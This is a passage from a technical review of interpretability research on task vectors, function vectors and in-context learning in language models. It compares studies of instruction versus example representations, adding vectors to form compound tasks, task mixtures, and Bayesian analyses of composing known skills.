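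This overlap is biased towards similarity because a head has to produce words from the same list in both cases. The patching results are better evidence. When Yang and colleagues patched the heads' average outputs into a bare prompt such as "Japan:", outputs from instructions and from examples improved accuracy by similar amounts, while outputs from a related task, naming the currency, did not improve it. The heads accounted for 10% to 90% of performance, depending on the task. They were mostly different from the top 20 function-vector heads, so the model can use one set of heads for both kinds of prompt and others that depend on the kind of prompt.

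Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, found separate mechanisms by another method. They multiplied each head's output by a trained gate between 0 and 1, and could suppress either instruction following or learning from examples without disrupting the other. But their results show why different heads are weak evidence of different representations. On syntax tasks, about 70% of heads helped in at least one of ten training runs and fewer than 2% helped in all ten, so even a single task can give different sets of heads. The method of Davidson and colleagues seems more consistent, since it gave nearly the same top heads for short and long instructions.

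These are the main comparisons, with a dash where a study did not make one:

| Study | Prompts | Direction | Effect | Heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues | Instructions, examples | More similar in later layers (shared heads only) | Both work, unequally | 4–7 of 20 shared |
| Luo and colleagues | Instructions, examples | Some similar top words | Similar average accuracy | – |
| Yang and colleagues | Instructions, examples | Similar top words | Similar average accuracy | 73% shared |
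| Nam and colleagues | Instructions, examples | – | – | Separable |
| Opiełka and colleagues | Two formats of examples | Nearly orthogonal | Different | Same heads important |
| Nadaf | Eight wordings | Little use for predicting transfer | Similar average accuracy | – |

Luo and colleagues also patched the whole hidden state, which includes the output of every head, while Davidson and colleagues used the outputs of only 20 heads. They can both be right if instructions and examples produce states that work equally well, but produce these states partly through different heads. The evidence is against a single vector that is the same in all three senses.

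### A vague instruction and a few examples

Davidson and colleagues see their results as support for the common practice of giving a model both an instruction and examples. But they used the best instructions they could find, so they didn't test whether examples make up for a vague one. That depends less on which attention heads are involved than on which tasks the instruction and the examples each rule out. "Name a city in this country" and "Greece → Athens" both leave open whether the user wants the capital or the largest city, even when given together. Adding the example "Australia → Canberra" would show that the user wants the capital, and so would using the word "capital" in the instruction.

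An example can also point to a task the user didn't intend. Yang and colleagues describe a prompt that pairs Siri with Apple, then the missile Hwasong-6 with North Korea, and asks about the Bluesmobile, a car from a film. The intended task was to name the maker, so the correct answer was Dodge, but the model answered "America". Prompts with such examples tended to activate the heads for "company" less and those for "country" more.

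Later text can override an instruction that it conflicts with. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to interpret one word as another, using 870 pairs of words. If the instruction was to read "letter" as "mouse", the model would complete "The cat chased the tiny gray" with "letter". Across all the pairs, the instruction raised the probability of the substitute word from 0% to 59%. Adding a sentence that used the word in its new sense, such as "The letter eats crumbs", changed little. But a single ordinary sentence, such as "The mouse eats crumbs", switched the preferred answer back to "mouse". Without the instruction, sentences like these had almost no effect.

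This result comes from one model and an unusual kind of instruction, and the added sentence was not a solved example. Still, it suggests that users can't rely on an instruction to override examples that don't fit it. The risk is probably greater with a vague instruction, because it does less to rule out the unintended task.

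## Adding task vectors to form a compound task

Davidson and colleagues combined two vectors for the same task, one from an instruction and one from examples. Adding vectors for two different tasks would be more useful if it worked. For example, a researcher could add a vector for checking an object's colour to one for checking its material to make a model check both, without writing examples of the combined task.

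### Colour plus material

Shi, Wei and Inoue (2026) tried this on three models in *On the Additive Compositionality of Task Vectors in Vision-Language Models*. Their pictures come from CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes of simple objects, and GQA, a set of photographs that Fu and colleagues also used. They use five subtasks on CLEVR (shape, colour, size, material and position), which make ten pairs, and only shape, colour and material on GQA, which make three. In the paper's printed examples, each picture comes with a short description and the answer is yes or no, as in "cube → yes" for the shape task and "red cube → no" for shape and colour together.

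Shi and colleagues extracted a vector $\theta$ for each subtask much as Hendel and colleagues had, from three examples and a dummy query. They then added the vectors for both subtasks to the hidden state of a prompt that contained only the real query:

$$\tilde h_{\text{query}}=h_{\text{query}}+\theta_{\text{colour}}+\theta_{\text{material}}$$

They compared this sum with three ordinary examples of the compound task in the prompt, with a single vector extracted directly from such examples, and with the sum of two subtask vectors chosen at random. Each score is an average over three random seeds, with 200 queries per task. These are some of the results for IDEFICS-8B, with the spread across seeds:

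| Task | Three examples | Direct vector | Summed vectors | Random sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR, colour and material | 92% ± 2 | 72% ± 4 | 90% ± 1 | 22% ± 3 |
| CLEVR, shape and colour | 83% ± 26 | 97% ± 3 | 76% ± 34 | 41% ± 2 |
| CLEVR, shape and position | 80% ± 6 | 69% ± 39 | 67% ± 16 | 39% ± 7 |
| CLEVR, size and material | 59% ± 17 | 51% ± 13 | 49% ± 12 | 38% ± 6 |
| GQA, shape and colour | 74% ± 15 | 65% ± 10 | 69% ± 10 | 21% ± 5 |

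Over all ten CLEVR pairs, the summed vectors averaged about 67%, close to the direct vector's 69% and well above the 39% for random sums. Colour and material is the clearest success, because the sum beat the direct vector by 18 points and hardly varied between seeds. For most other pairs, the results vary too much between seeds to tell which vector is better. On shape and colour, three runs of 96%, 96% and 36% would give roughly the reported average and spread, so the sum may have worked well with some sets of examples and failed with others.

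Adding three vectors gave mixed results. On colour, size and material, the sum scored 96% and the direct vector 86%. On shape, colour and position, the sum scored 52% and the direct vector 77%. The sum can still do slightly better when position is included, as it did on shape, material and position, where it scored 62% and the direct vector 57%.

Adding task vectors worked much less well on CLEVR in the other two models. In Qwen2-VL-7B, the direct vectors for five pairs averaged 64%, but the sums scored only 18–25%. The model could therefore use a single vector for these compound tasks, but not one made by addition. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the sums scored 14–27%, and the direct vectors also failed on three of the five pairs. On GQA, the sums scored 58–69% in these two models, about as well as the direct vectors. But the results depend on the number of examples in a way that is hard to explain. For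 shape and colour on GQA, LLaVA's summed vectors scored 24% when each came from two examples and 69% when each came from three, although accuracy with ordinary examples in the prompt hardly changed.

Shi and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between the summed and direct vectors. In IDEFICS-8B, it was 0.74–0.83 in the layers they examined, compared with 0.62–0.71 for random sums. But high similarity did not guarantee that a sum would work, since the similarity was even higher, at 0.85–0.90, in Qwen2-VL and LLaVA, where the sums mostly failed on CLEVR.

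Shi and colleagues also compared which attention heads matter after each kind of injection. They set one head's output to zero at a time and measured how much the model's scores for all possible next tokens changed. The ten heads with the largest effect for the summed vector and the ten for the direct vector had an overlap of 0.7. Two random lists of ten, out of roughly a thousand heads, would share almost none. However, the measure counts any change in the output, even one unrelated to the right answer, and there is no overlap figure for random sums to compare with the 0.7. Heads that help the model output "yes" or "no" would probably be on both lists whichever subtasks were summed.

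They also argue that compound tasks are built from the same parts as simple ones, because a word such as "red" has nearly the same hidden state in a colour prompt as in a colour-and-size prompt. The cosine similarity was about 0.9 for matching words and 0.3 for different words. This is weak evidence about tasks, since a word is likely to have similar hidden states in any two similar prompts.

### What yes-or-no answers can show

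The query already includes everything the model has to check, such as the words "red cube" alongside a picture, so the model may need a vector to tell it little more than to answer yes or no. With no examples and no vector, IDEFICS-8B scored 0% on shape and material and 18% on shape and colour. Random yes-or-no guesses would score 50%, so the model presumably gave some other kind of answer most of the time. Part of the improvement from any of the vectors is therefore likely to come from getting the model to answer yes or no.

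The results with random pairs suggest that the task vectors encode more than the answer format. All the subtasks seem to share the same format, yet adding the right pair of vectors worked far better than adding a random pair. This held on GQA even though any two of its three subtasks include at least one of the right ones. But every random pair scored below 50%, so adding the wrong vectors may have stopped the model from answering yes or no, rather than making it check the wrong attributes.

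It also matters how often the right answer is yes, which Shi and colleagues don't report. Suppose that each attribute in the description fits the picture half the time, independently of the other. Both then fit in only a quarter of the queries, and a model that always answers "no" scores 75%. A model that checks only the colour would also score 75%, because it is right whenever the colour doesn't fit and half the time when it does:

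$$\tfrac12\times 1+\tfrac12\times\tfrac12=0.75$$

Under these assumptions, colour and material would be the only pair on CLEVR for which the sum clearly made IDEFICS-8B check both attributes. With three attributes, always answering "no" would score 87.5%, so the 96% on colour, size and material is less impressive than it looks. The real proportions may be different, but one result suggests that in some tasks one answer is correct much more often than the other. On size and position, LLaVA's direct vector scored 95% with no variation between seeds, as a model would if it gave every query the same answer and that answer was usually right.

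A summed vector can make IDEFICS-8B judge a two-part description about as accurately as a directly extracted one, but this doesn't establish that the model performs two subtasks because it received two vectors. A harder test would require an open answer, such as "red, metal". The model could not get both words right by default, and its answer would show whether it did only one of the subtasks. Li and colleagues found that a vector worked for the first of two subtasks but not the second, which suggests that doing only one is a real possibility.

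### Subtracting what the tasks share

Another weakness of plain addition is that it double-counts whatever the two vectors share. If the colour vector is $g+c$ and the material vector is $g+m$, where $g$ is whatever all these picture tasks have in common, their sum is $2g+c+m$. The vector for the compound task might be closer to $g+c+m$. The extra $g$ could hurt, or it could help by making the intervention stronger. Shi and colleagues don't report doubling the direct vector, so some of the sum's 18-point advantage on colour and material could come from its greater strength.

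In 2023, Todd and colleagues had used a form of addition that removes the shared part. Take the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". One task is to copy the first item (Italy), another is to give the capital of the first item (Rome), and a third is to copy the last item (France). They combined the function vectors for these three tasks to make a vector for a fourth, giving the capital of the last item (Paris):

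$$v_{\text{last, capital}}^{*}=v_{\text{last, copy}}+v_{\text{first, capital}}-v_{\text{first, copy}}$$

If each vector is the sum of a part for the position and a part for the operation, this works out exactly:

$$(\text{last}+\text{copy})+(\text{first}+\text{capital})-(\text{first}+\text{copy})=\text{last}+\text{capital}$$

The four vectors would then form a parallelogram. Subtraction is necessary here because "first" and "copy" contradict the task that the new vector should represent. Colour and material don't contradict each other, which may be why plain addition sometimes worked for Shi and colleagues.

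Todd and colleagues tested eight such combinations, all of them operations on the last item of a list. The prompts contained no examples, except in the columns for ten examples:

| Operation on the last item | GPT-J: ten examples | Direct vector | Combined vector | Llama 2 70B: ten examples | Direct vector | Combined vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 32% | 15% | 60% | 81% | 91% | 94% |
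| First letter, capitalised | 75% | 76% | 95% | 67% | 60% | 68% |
| Past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% | 98% | 93% | 94% |
| Antonym | 25% | 2% | 7% | 67% | 43% | 47% |
| French translation | 45% | 16% | 6% | 84% | 13% | 17% |

In GPT-J, the combined vector for capitals was almost twice as accurate as giving the model ten examples of the task. In Llama 2 13B, however, it scored only 37%, compared with 73% for the direct vector and 86% for ten examples. Averaged over the eight tasks, the combined vector did better than the direct one in GPT-J (43% against 31%), slightly worse in Llama 2 13B (45% against 49%) and slightly better in Llama 2 70B (65% against 62%).

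The combined vector failed at French translation in all three models, scoring 6–17%. The direct vector also did badly, so the arithmetic was probably not the main difficulty. Todd and colleagues suggest that the successes may depend on the model having separate mechanisms for selecting a word and for transforming it. These tests are more convincing than yes-or-no questions in one respect, because a model is unlikely to produce "Paris" from a list of five countries without both selecting France and finding its capital.

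### Either task, or both at once

A sum of task vectors looks much like the mixtures that Yan and colleagues found in small transformers, where the weights follow the probability of each task. A mixture of two tasks has weights that add up to one:

$$v_{\text{mix}}=\lambda v_1+(1-\lambda)v_2,\qquad v_{\text{sum}}=v_1+v_2$$

A mixture of two task vectors is meant to leave the model undecided between the tasks, while their sum is meant to make it do both. Suppose that $v_1$ is for naming a country's capital, $v_2$ is for writing the input in uppercase, and the query is "Greece". Given the mixture, the model should assign some probability to "Athens" and some to "GREECE", but given the sum it should answer "ATHENS". Yet with equal weights the sum is exactly twice the mixture, so the two vectors differ only in length. Any difference in the model's answers has to come from how the later layers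 respond to that length.

The first kind of behaviour is well documented. In *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) wrote prompts that mix 20 examples of each of several tasks in random order. In one set, the tasks were to add two numbers and give the answer in digits or in English, French or Spanish words. For the query "91 + 83", Llama-3 70B gave the four correct answers probabilities of about 52%, 13%, 11% and 22%. GPT-3.5 and Qwen-1.5 72B also spread their predictions over at least two tasks in every set, though the models favoured different tasks. When the tasks were to name a country's capital, name its continent or capitalise its name, GPT-3.5 strongly favoured naming the capital.

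This behaviour doesn't require training on mixed prompts. Xiong, Cai and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 on prompts that each showed only one task, such as returning the second character of a string. When they then mixed examples of two tasks in a prompt, the model's output probabilities roughly matched the proportions of the examples. A Bayesian learner that assumed one task per prompt would usually favour the task with more examples much more strongly. If each example has a probability of 0.9 under its own task and 0.02 under the other, then 12 examples of one task and 8 of the other favour the first by $45^4$, or about four million to one. The model's probabilities thus seem to reflect the share of examples for each task more than uncertainty about which single task is right.

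To see what happens inside Llama-3 8B, they extracted its task vectors from mixed prompts. On a two-dimensional map, the vectors from prompts that mixed two tasks lay roughly on the line between the vectors for the separate tasks, at a point that depended on the proportions of the mix. They then patched weighted averages of two single-task vectors into prompts without examples. The model gave probability to both answers, as it had with mixed examples, but it gave more to irrelevant answers, and the probabilities followed $\lambda$ less closely. Averaging the vectors is enough to produce a mixture of answers, but it doesn't fully explain what the model does with mixed examples.

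After writing the first token, the model also usually stops mixing tasks and continues with just one, which Xiong, Cai and colleagues call generation collapse. Their tests give no evidence that the model can do two tasks at once, because an answer that combined two of the tasks in a set would have counted as an error unless it was also the answer to another task in the set. A weighted average may still help with a compound task, as it seemed to when Fu and colleagues combined their vectors for "above" and "right".

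A task can also dominate a sum because its vector is longer. If one vector is $(3,0)$ and the other is $(0,1)$, their sum $(3,1)$ has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the first and only 0.32 with the second. *ORBIT* (2026) reports this problem for vectors that steer behavioural traits. The lengths of these vectors vary a good deal between layers, and the trait with the longest vector in one layer may not have the longest in another. *ORBIT* proposes rotating the hidden state instead of adding to it. Shi and colleagues added their vectors without adjusting the lengths, which could be one reason some pairs worked much better than others.

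### Steps that depend on each other

A plain sum of two task vectors can't indicate which step comes first, because $v_1+v_2=v_2+v_1$. Order makes no difference when a model checks colour and material, or when it gives the opposite of a verb and puts it in the past tense, one of the compound tasks in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025). But reversing "cat" and then taking the first letter gives "t", while taking the first letter and then reversing it gives "c". A sum is also a single vector, so the rank-one limit that Dong and colleagues describe would apply to it too.

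Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Chain-of-Thought*, approach two-step tasks from the other end. They extract a vector from examples of the compound task and patch it into prompts for each step alone. One task is to give the opposite of a word and capitalise it, so "fast" becomes "Slow". They measure how much of the benefit of examples the vector recovers:

$$\text{strength}=\frac{\text{accuracy with the vector}-\text{accuracy without examples}}{\text{accuracy with examples}-\text{accuracy without examples}}$$

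In Llama-3.1-8B the average strength was 0.66, but it was often much higher for one component task than for the other. The vector for "fast → Slow" had a strength of 0.92 for opposites and 0.24 for capitalising. When the compound task was to choose the last word of a list and give its first letter, the strength was 0.29 for choosing the word and 1.01 for giving the letter. The 1.01 is less informative than it looks, because when the query is a single word, choosing the last word changes nothing and giving its first letter is the whole compound task.

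Yang and colleagues also blocked attention to the examples from a chosen layer onwards. When they started at some of the middle layers, the model often gave the result of only one step, such as "slow". When they started later, it gave the full answer. Apparently the model picks up the two steps at different depths. If so, a sum injected at one layer may suit one step but not the other. This problem would not arise with two attributes that the model can check at the same time.

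Negation is a harder case, though the evidence is indirect because nobody has added vectors for it. To understand "I do not call customer service often", a reader has to find the negation word and then work out which words it affects (its scope). Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, extracted task vectors and function vectors for each of these tasks in GPT-J and Qwen3-4B, and tested the vectors only on sentences that the model handled correctly with ten examples. The best accuracy for finding the negation word was about 90% in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3-4B. The best accuracy for scope was between 0% and 50%, depending on the model, the kind of vector and the form of the answer.

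These results suggest, but only weakly, that a vector can represent the first step but not the step that depends on it. The success on the first step may be partly an illusion, because always answering "not" would be right for 64.7% of all the sentences, slightly more often than either model was with ten examples. The failure on scope is also hard to interpret. Most of the answers contain several words, and a single vector often loses its effect after the first. One version avoided that problem by having the model give only the last word of the scope, and the vectors still had very little effect in GPT-J. But with ten examples GPT-J got only 24.5% of those answers right and Qwen3-4B 32.6%, while repeating the last word of the sentence would have scored 56.9%. The models had probably not inferred the task from the examples, so there was probably no good representation of it to extract.

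## Combining known skills when the instruction or the task is new

Adding task vectors requires access to a model's hidden states. Someone who only writes prompts has to convey a compound task with an instruction and examples, and the wording or the task itself may not have appeared in the model's training data. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, by Tong, Zeng and Zhang, analyses both problems using Xie and colleagues' Bayesian account, in which the model infers which of its training tasks produced the prompt.

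### An instruction never paired with the task

Tong and colleagues call an instruction $i$ unsupported for a task $t^*$ if the two never appear together in the training data, so that $p(i\mid t^*)=0$. Their main example is the word "revert". In Indian English, "please revert with the numbers" means "please reply with the numbers", but a model trained on a lot of code will mostly have seen "revert" used for undoing a change. The word can be common in the training data and still be unsupported for replying to an email.

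Ordinary Bayesian updating fails here because an instruction with zero probability under the right task gives that task a posterior probability of zero, which no number of examples can raise. Tong and colleagues therefore replace the zero with an assumed value. They draw a straight line from the embedding (the token vectors) of a familiar instruction for the task, such as "reply", to the embedding of the odd instruction. They assume that the log-likelihood ratio between each rival task and the right one changes smoothly along this line and is still finite at the end. The odd instruction then counts against the right task by a fixed amount, which examples can outweigh.

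For a large enough number of examples $N$, the result in its simplest form is

$$\big|M(y\mid z_N)-p(y\mid x,t^*)\big|\;\le\;\beta e^{-\alpha N}+\varepsilon$$

Here $M(y\mid z_N)$ is the probability that the model gives the answer $y$ after a prompt $z_N$ containing $N$ examples and the query $x$, and $p(y\mid x,t^*)$ is the probability of $y$ under the correct task. The first term shrinks exponentially as $N$ grows. Its rate $\alpha$ depends on how much evidence a typical example provides against the closest rival task, and $\beta$ covers whatever stays fixed as $N$ grows, including the penalty from the odd instruction. The last term, $\varepsilon$, is the gap between the real model and the ideal learner, and more examples don't necessarily reduce it.

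The theorem also assumes that the right task is on a finite list of training tasks, and that the examples are independent and on average distinguish every pair of tasks. But its conclusion depends mostly on the penalty being finite, since evidence that grows with $N$ eventually outweighs any fixed amount. As Tong and colleagues acknowledge, the training data don't determine how a model treats an instruction it has never seen with the task, so $\varepsilon$ could be large in exactly the cases the theorem is about. The argument is more convincing when the instruction is very rare for the task but not unseen, because ordinary Bayesian updating then makes the penalty finite.

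An odd instruction does less harm if the prompt uses it consistently. Suppose that there are two equally likely tasks and that each example adds 2 to the log-odds of the right one. With invented costs for the odd instructions, the probability of the right task is:

| Examples | One odd instruction, total cost 6 | A different one for each example, cost 1.5 each | A different one for each example, cost 2.5 each |
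|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12% | 73% | 27% |
| 4 | 88% | 88% | 12% |
| 8 | over 99.9% | 98% | 2% |

The penalty in the first column is the same whether the instruction appears once or before every example, because the copies reflect a single choice of words. This applies to a company that writes "operation: Atlas" in every record. If the records come from several clients, each with its own private label, each label is a new piece of misleading evidence, and more examples help only if they add evidence faster than the labels offset it.

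This difference comes from the assumed structure of the training data, so a model has to learn it. Tong and colleagues trained small transformers on prompts in which some instructions were copies of each other. As predicted, the models responded to the number of distinct instructions, not the number of copies. But they had barely learned to use the instructions, since each extra distinct one changed the log-odds between two answers by only about 0.0003, compared with about 2.6 for an ideal learner.

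They also tested a large model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, on a single addition problem with the answer 1345. The prompt included 1 to 50 examples whose answers were always sums, but the sign between the numbers was always a plus, always a multiplication sign, or chosen at random from multiplication, division and minus signs. With only multiplication signs, the model's confidence in the correct digits recovered as examples were added, but with random signs it stayed low and erratic. This matches the theory, although this is only one problem, and mixing signs at random also gives the model fewer examples of each.

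### How much an example adds

The rate $\alpha$ depends on which examples the prompt contains. To test this, Tong and colleagues asked two Qwen3 models to name a sport for a country or a person, such as a founder, for a company. For each task they made ten ambiguous pairs, which fit several rules, and ten identifying pairs, which point to one. An identifying pair for sports names a distinctive national or traditional sport. Each cell gives the accuracy with ambiguous examples first and identifying ones second:

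| Task and model | Two examples | Four examples | Eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports, Qwen3-30B | 12% / 18% | 15% / 41% | 16% / 56% |
| Sports, Qwen3-235B | 27% / 42% | 27% / 54% | 20% / 60% |
| People, Qwen3-30B | 74% / 91% | 78% / 95% | 82% / 99% |
| People, Qwen3-235B | 71% / 94% | 71% / 93% | 65% / 85% |

The gap between the two kinds of example grew with more examples on sports, as the theory predicts, but stayed at 17 to 23 points on people. On people, the larger model did worse with eight identifying examples than with two. The sports results may also overstate the effect, because the two sets of pairs contain different answers. A prompt full of traditional sports shows the model what kind of word to give, as well as which rule to follow.

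A second experiment avoids this problem by using examples whose evidence about the task is known exactly. The tasks are to add, subtract or multiply two numbers and take the remainder after division by 17. The input (0, 0) gives 0 under all three, so it can't distinguish them, while some inputs give three different answers and so identify the task. When a quarter of the examples identified the task, small trained transformers put 66% of their probability on the wrong tasks after one example, 45% after eight and 5% after 64. An ideal learner would have put 50%, 8% and almost none on them. When every example identified the task, the transformers put only 6% on the wrong tasks after eight. Informative examples clearly help these models, but the models use much less of the information in them than they could.

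Tong and colleagues did not look at attention, so they can't say whether the large models gave extra weight to examples that identify the task, as the function-vector heads in Gemma-2 2B did.

### Reaching a new task through known steps

If the task itself is missing from training, its prior is zero, and a Bayesian learner with a fixed list of tasks can never choose it. Tong and colleagues' way around this is a plan that breaks the task into steps the model does know. At each step, the model gets a new prompt with an instruction for that step, examples of it, and the result of the previous step. The error of a plan with $K$ steps is then at most the sum of the errors of the steps:

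$$\text{error}\;\le\;\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\Big[\beta_k e^{-\alpha_k N}+\varepsilon_k\Big]$$

If each of ten steps goes wrong 1% of the time, the chance that at least one goes wrong is at most 10%, and a single bad step can ruin the whole plan.

The theorem assumes that the list of steps is given, along with examples that show every intermediate result. It doesn't explain how a model would discover the steps, which is often the hard part of a new task. Each step must also work on any result that the earlier steps can produce. *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2025) gives a related reason why composed functions are harder for transformers than weighted sums or products of functions: the inner function changes the inputs that the outer one receives.

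In the cleanest test, small transformers trained on only three operations: add 1, double, and subtract 3, all with remainders after division by 17. Doing these in order turns $x$ into $2x-1$, which was never a training task. Tong and colleagues compared a direct attempt with the plan made of known steps and with another plan of the same length. The other plan also ends at $2x-1$, but its first two steps, "add 2" and "double and subtract 2", were not in the training data. These are the error rates:

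| Examples | Direct | Known steps | Plan with unknown steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.4% | 45.6% | 87.7% |
| 4 | 97.4% | 7.2% | 87.7% |
| 16 | 96.3% | 1.6% | 90.4% |
| 64 | 96.5% | 0.8% | 89.8% |

Guessing among 17 numbers would be wrong 94% of the time, so the direct attempts failed completely. The third column rules out the explanation that intermediate steps of any kind would have helped. The errors are also consistent with the bound. With four examples, the error rates of the three steps sum to 7.36%, and the whole plan was wrong 7.25% of the time.

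These models had seen only three tasks, so the failure of the direct attempts is less general than it looks. Yan and colleagues found that small transformers trained on many tasks develop a second mode of inference that can handle new tasks. Such a model might learn $2x-1$ from examples without a plan.

The other test used Llama 3.2 3B, which could already add numbers of up to five digits. After training it on six-digit addition, Tong and colleagues gave it seven-digit problems such as 1,234,561 + 1,323,212. In one plan, the model splits off the last digits, adds 123,456 and 132,321, multiplies the result by ten, and adds 3, the sum of the last digits. The model got 10,000 training examples for each operation in this plan and did much better with it than without a plan. In a second plan, the model splits off the millions instead. It got no extra training for this plan and did worse with it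 than when it answered directly.

The extra training makes this comparison hard to interpret. It confirms that a plan's success depends on the model's ability to do each step, but the first plan might have lost much of its advantage if the model had practised both. The second plan includes a six-digit addition, 234,561 + 323,212, which the model had practised, so the plan's failure probably comes from its other steps.

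### When examples of the parts get in the way

In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu, Shi and Liang found that, without a plan, adding examples of each simple task to a prompt with a few examples of the compound task usually makes the model worse at the compound task. They tested 12 models, from Llama 7B to Llama 3.3 70B, on nine compound tasks written with arbitrary symbols. An asterisk before two words means "give the opposites", so `* Dry Lie` becomes "Wet Stand". A hash after them means "swap", so `Sad Less #` becomes "Less Sad". With both symbols, `* Rich Humble #` becomes "Proud Poor". The models already know opposites, but they have to learn what the symbols mean from the prompt.

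Each prompt contained the examples in random order. Adding compound examples raised accuracy, while adding simple ones lowered it in most settings. Llama 13B's average accuracy fell by 7.5% when the number of examples for each simple task rose from 2 to 30.

Many of the wrong answers were correct for one of the simple tasks. As Liu and colleagues added examples of opposites, the models more often gave only the opposites ("Poor Proud" for the query above). Xiong, Cai and colleagues had seen something similar with mixed prompts, where a model's answers followed each task's share of the examples. A model that doesn't use one of the two symbols can match the compound query to either simple task.

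The symbols mattered more than the words. Adding simple examples made little difference when Liu and colleagues replaced the asterisk and hash with brackets in the compound examples and the query, but it still affected the answers when they kept the symbols and changed what the compound examples showed. In three middle layers of Mistral 7B, the attention outputs for simple and compound queries were about as similar as those for two queries of the same kind. On another compound task, which the models did well, the outputs for the two kinds of query were easier to tell apart.

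Showing the intermediate result in the compound examples, a basic form of chain-of-thought prompting, did not reliably help. For `* Grow Respect #`, a model correctly wrote "Shrink Disrespect" as the first step. It should then have only swapped the words, but it also took their opposites again, which gave "Respect Grow". It had treated the second step like the compound examples instead of the swapping ones.

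The fix is to tell the model which step each example belongs to. Liu and colleagues' expanded chain-of-thought rewrites every simple example as a compound one with missing parts:

```
Step1: * Dry Lie         Step2: Wet Stand     Step3: ???
Step1: ???               Step2: Sad Less #    Step3: Less Sad
Step1: * Rich Humble #   Step2: Poor Proud #  Step3: Proud Poor
```

These are some of the results with 30 examples of each simple task and two of the compound task, averaged over the tasks:

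| Model | Answers only | Chain-of-thought | Expanded chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 32.6% | 42.2% | 47.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 49.6% | 45.9% | 47.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 80.8% | 77.6% | 87.2% |
| Mistral 8x7B | 71.2% | 77.6% | 87.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.2% | 92.2% | 91.3% |
| Mean of all 12 models | 63.6% | 66.7% | 73.4% |

The expanded version was best for 10 of the 12 models. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the strongest, gained 15 points from ordinary chain-of-thought, and adding the step labels gave no further gain, so stronger models may infer the alignment without them. Liu and colleagues did not test the most powerful models of the time.

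They also prove that alignment can reduce the number of examples needed. If each of $T$ steps is one of $|\mathcal{H}|$ possible functions, treating the compound task as a single unknown function means choosing among $|\mathcal{H}|^T$ candidates, so the number of examples needed grows with $T\ln|\mathcal{H}|$. If the learner knows which examples belong to which step, the number for each step grows only with $\ln|\mathcal{H}|+\ln T$. With 100 possible functions and five steps, the two quantities are about 23 and 6. Any learner that can't tell the sets of examples apart must fail on some compound tasks. These results describe the best possible learning rule and don't establish that a transformer follows one. As with the plan in Tong and colleagues' work, a person supplies the decomposition through the step labels, and the model only has to use it.

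### Training on the parts before the whole

A model may not need step labels if its training data always present the parts in the same order. Lee, Lampinen and colleagues (2025), in *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning*, trained eight-layer transformers on prompts of this kind. The compound task is

$$y=b^{\,a^{x}}\bmod 59$$

where "mod 59" means the remainder after division by 59. A typical prompt shows ten examples of $a^x \bmod 59$, then ten of $b^x \bmod 59$, and finally four of the compound task with the same $a$ and $b$. Training covered every value of $a$ and $b$ but only 80% of the pairs, and the tests used the remaining pairs.

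The model can't pass the answer to the first subtask on to the second. For example, suppose 7 replaces 59, with $a=3$, $b=5$ and $x=2$. The first subtask gives $3^2=9$, which leaves remainder 2, and the second subtask turns 2 into 4, because $5^2=25$ leaves remainder 4. But the right answer is the remainder of $5^9$, which is 6. The remainders of powers of 5 repeat every six steps here, not every seven, so the exponent 9 has to be reduced to 3, its remainder after division by 6, before the second stage. The model must infer from the examples that $a$ is 3 and then do a slightly different calculation with it than in the first subtask.

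The trained models answered the first compound query in a new prompt, with no compound example before it, with far fewer errors than a guessing model would make. Lee and colleagues also trained comparison models on the same kinds of examples but never put simple and compound ones in the same prompt. These models also became accurate on new pairs after enough compound examples, but they levelled off with somewhat more errors. The main benefit of showing simple examples first is therefore that the model can answer compound queries without a compound example.

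Simple classifiers could predict both $b$ and the reduced exponent from the hidden states during the compound part of the prompt. They did best in layers 5 and 6 of the eight, and much worse on the comparison models. Lee and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational because they did not patch or remove anything inside the model.

They changed the prompt by following the simple examples with mismatched compound examples, which used different values of $a$ and $b$. Models trained with only four or eight compound examples per prompt failed, and adding more compound examples did not help. Models trained with four simple examples of each part and 16 compound examples improved slightly as the number of mismatched examples grew. These models seem to use the simple examples for the first answer and then partly switch to learning from the compound examples directly. A model that relies on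 the simple examples thus keeps relying on them even when they don't match the compound task. However, a mismatched prompt is unlike anything in the model's training, which could explain some of the failure.

These results probably differ so sharply from Liu and colleagues' because Lee and colleagues trained their models on 200 million sequences in which the position of an example showed which part it belonged to. The language models had no such training, and their examples came in random order. *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* (2023) also found that suitable training matters. A transformer trained on very few compositions of functions could apply a huge number of new ones, and it did considerably better when it wrote out the intermediate results.

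### Whether an explicit task representation helps

It would be natural to think that a model composes badly because it has no clear representation of the task. Kobayashi, Schug and colleagues (2024), in *When can transformers compositionally generalize in-context?*, tested this on tasks built from six modules. Each module $\theta_m$ is a set of weights, and a task code $z$ specifies how much of each to use:

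$$W(z)=\sum_{m=1}^{6} z_m\,\theta_m,\qquad y=a^{\top}\sigma\big(W(z)\,x\big)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function and $a$ is a fixed vector. A transformer received examples $(x,y)$ and had to predict the output for a new $x$. Training left out some combinations of modules.

An ordinary transformer did fairly well on the combinations it had trained on and failed on new ones. Yet a linear decoder fitted only to familiar tasks could read the code $z$ from the transformer's hidden states on the new tasks, so the model had inferred the task but could not carry it out.

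Kobayashi and colleagues then split the two jobs between two networks. The transformer produces a code, and a second network builds weights from that code and applies them to the query. This modified model succeeded on the new combinations but failed completely on a control task whose weights did not come from the six modules. The ordinary transformer had slight success on the control task, so the modified model had specialised in recombining the modules.

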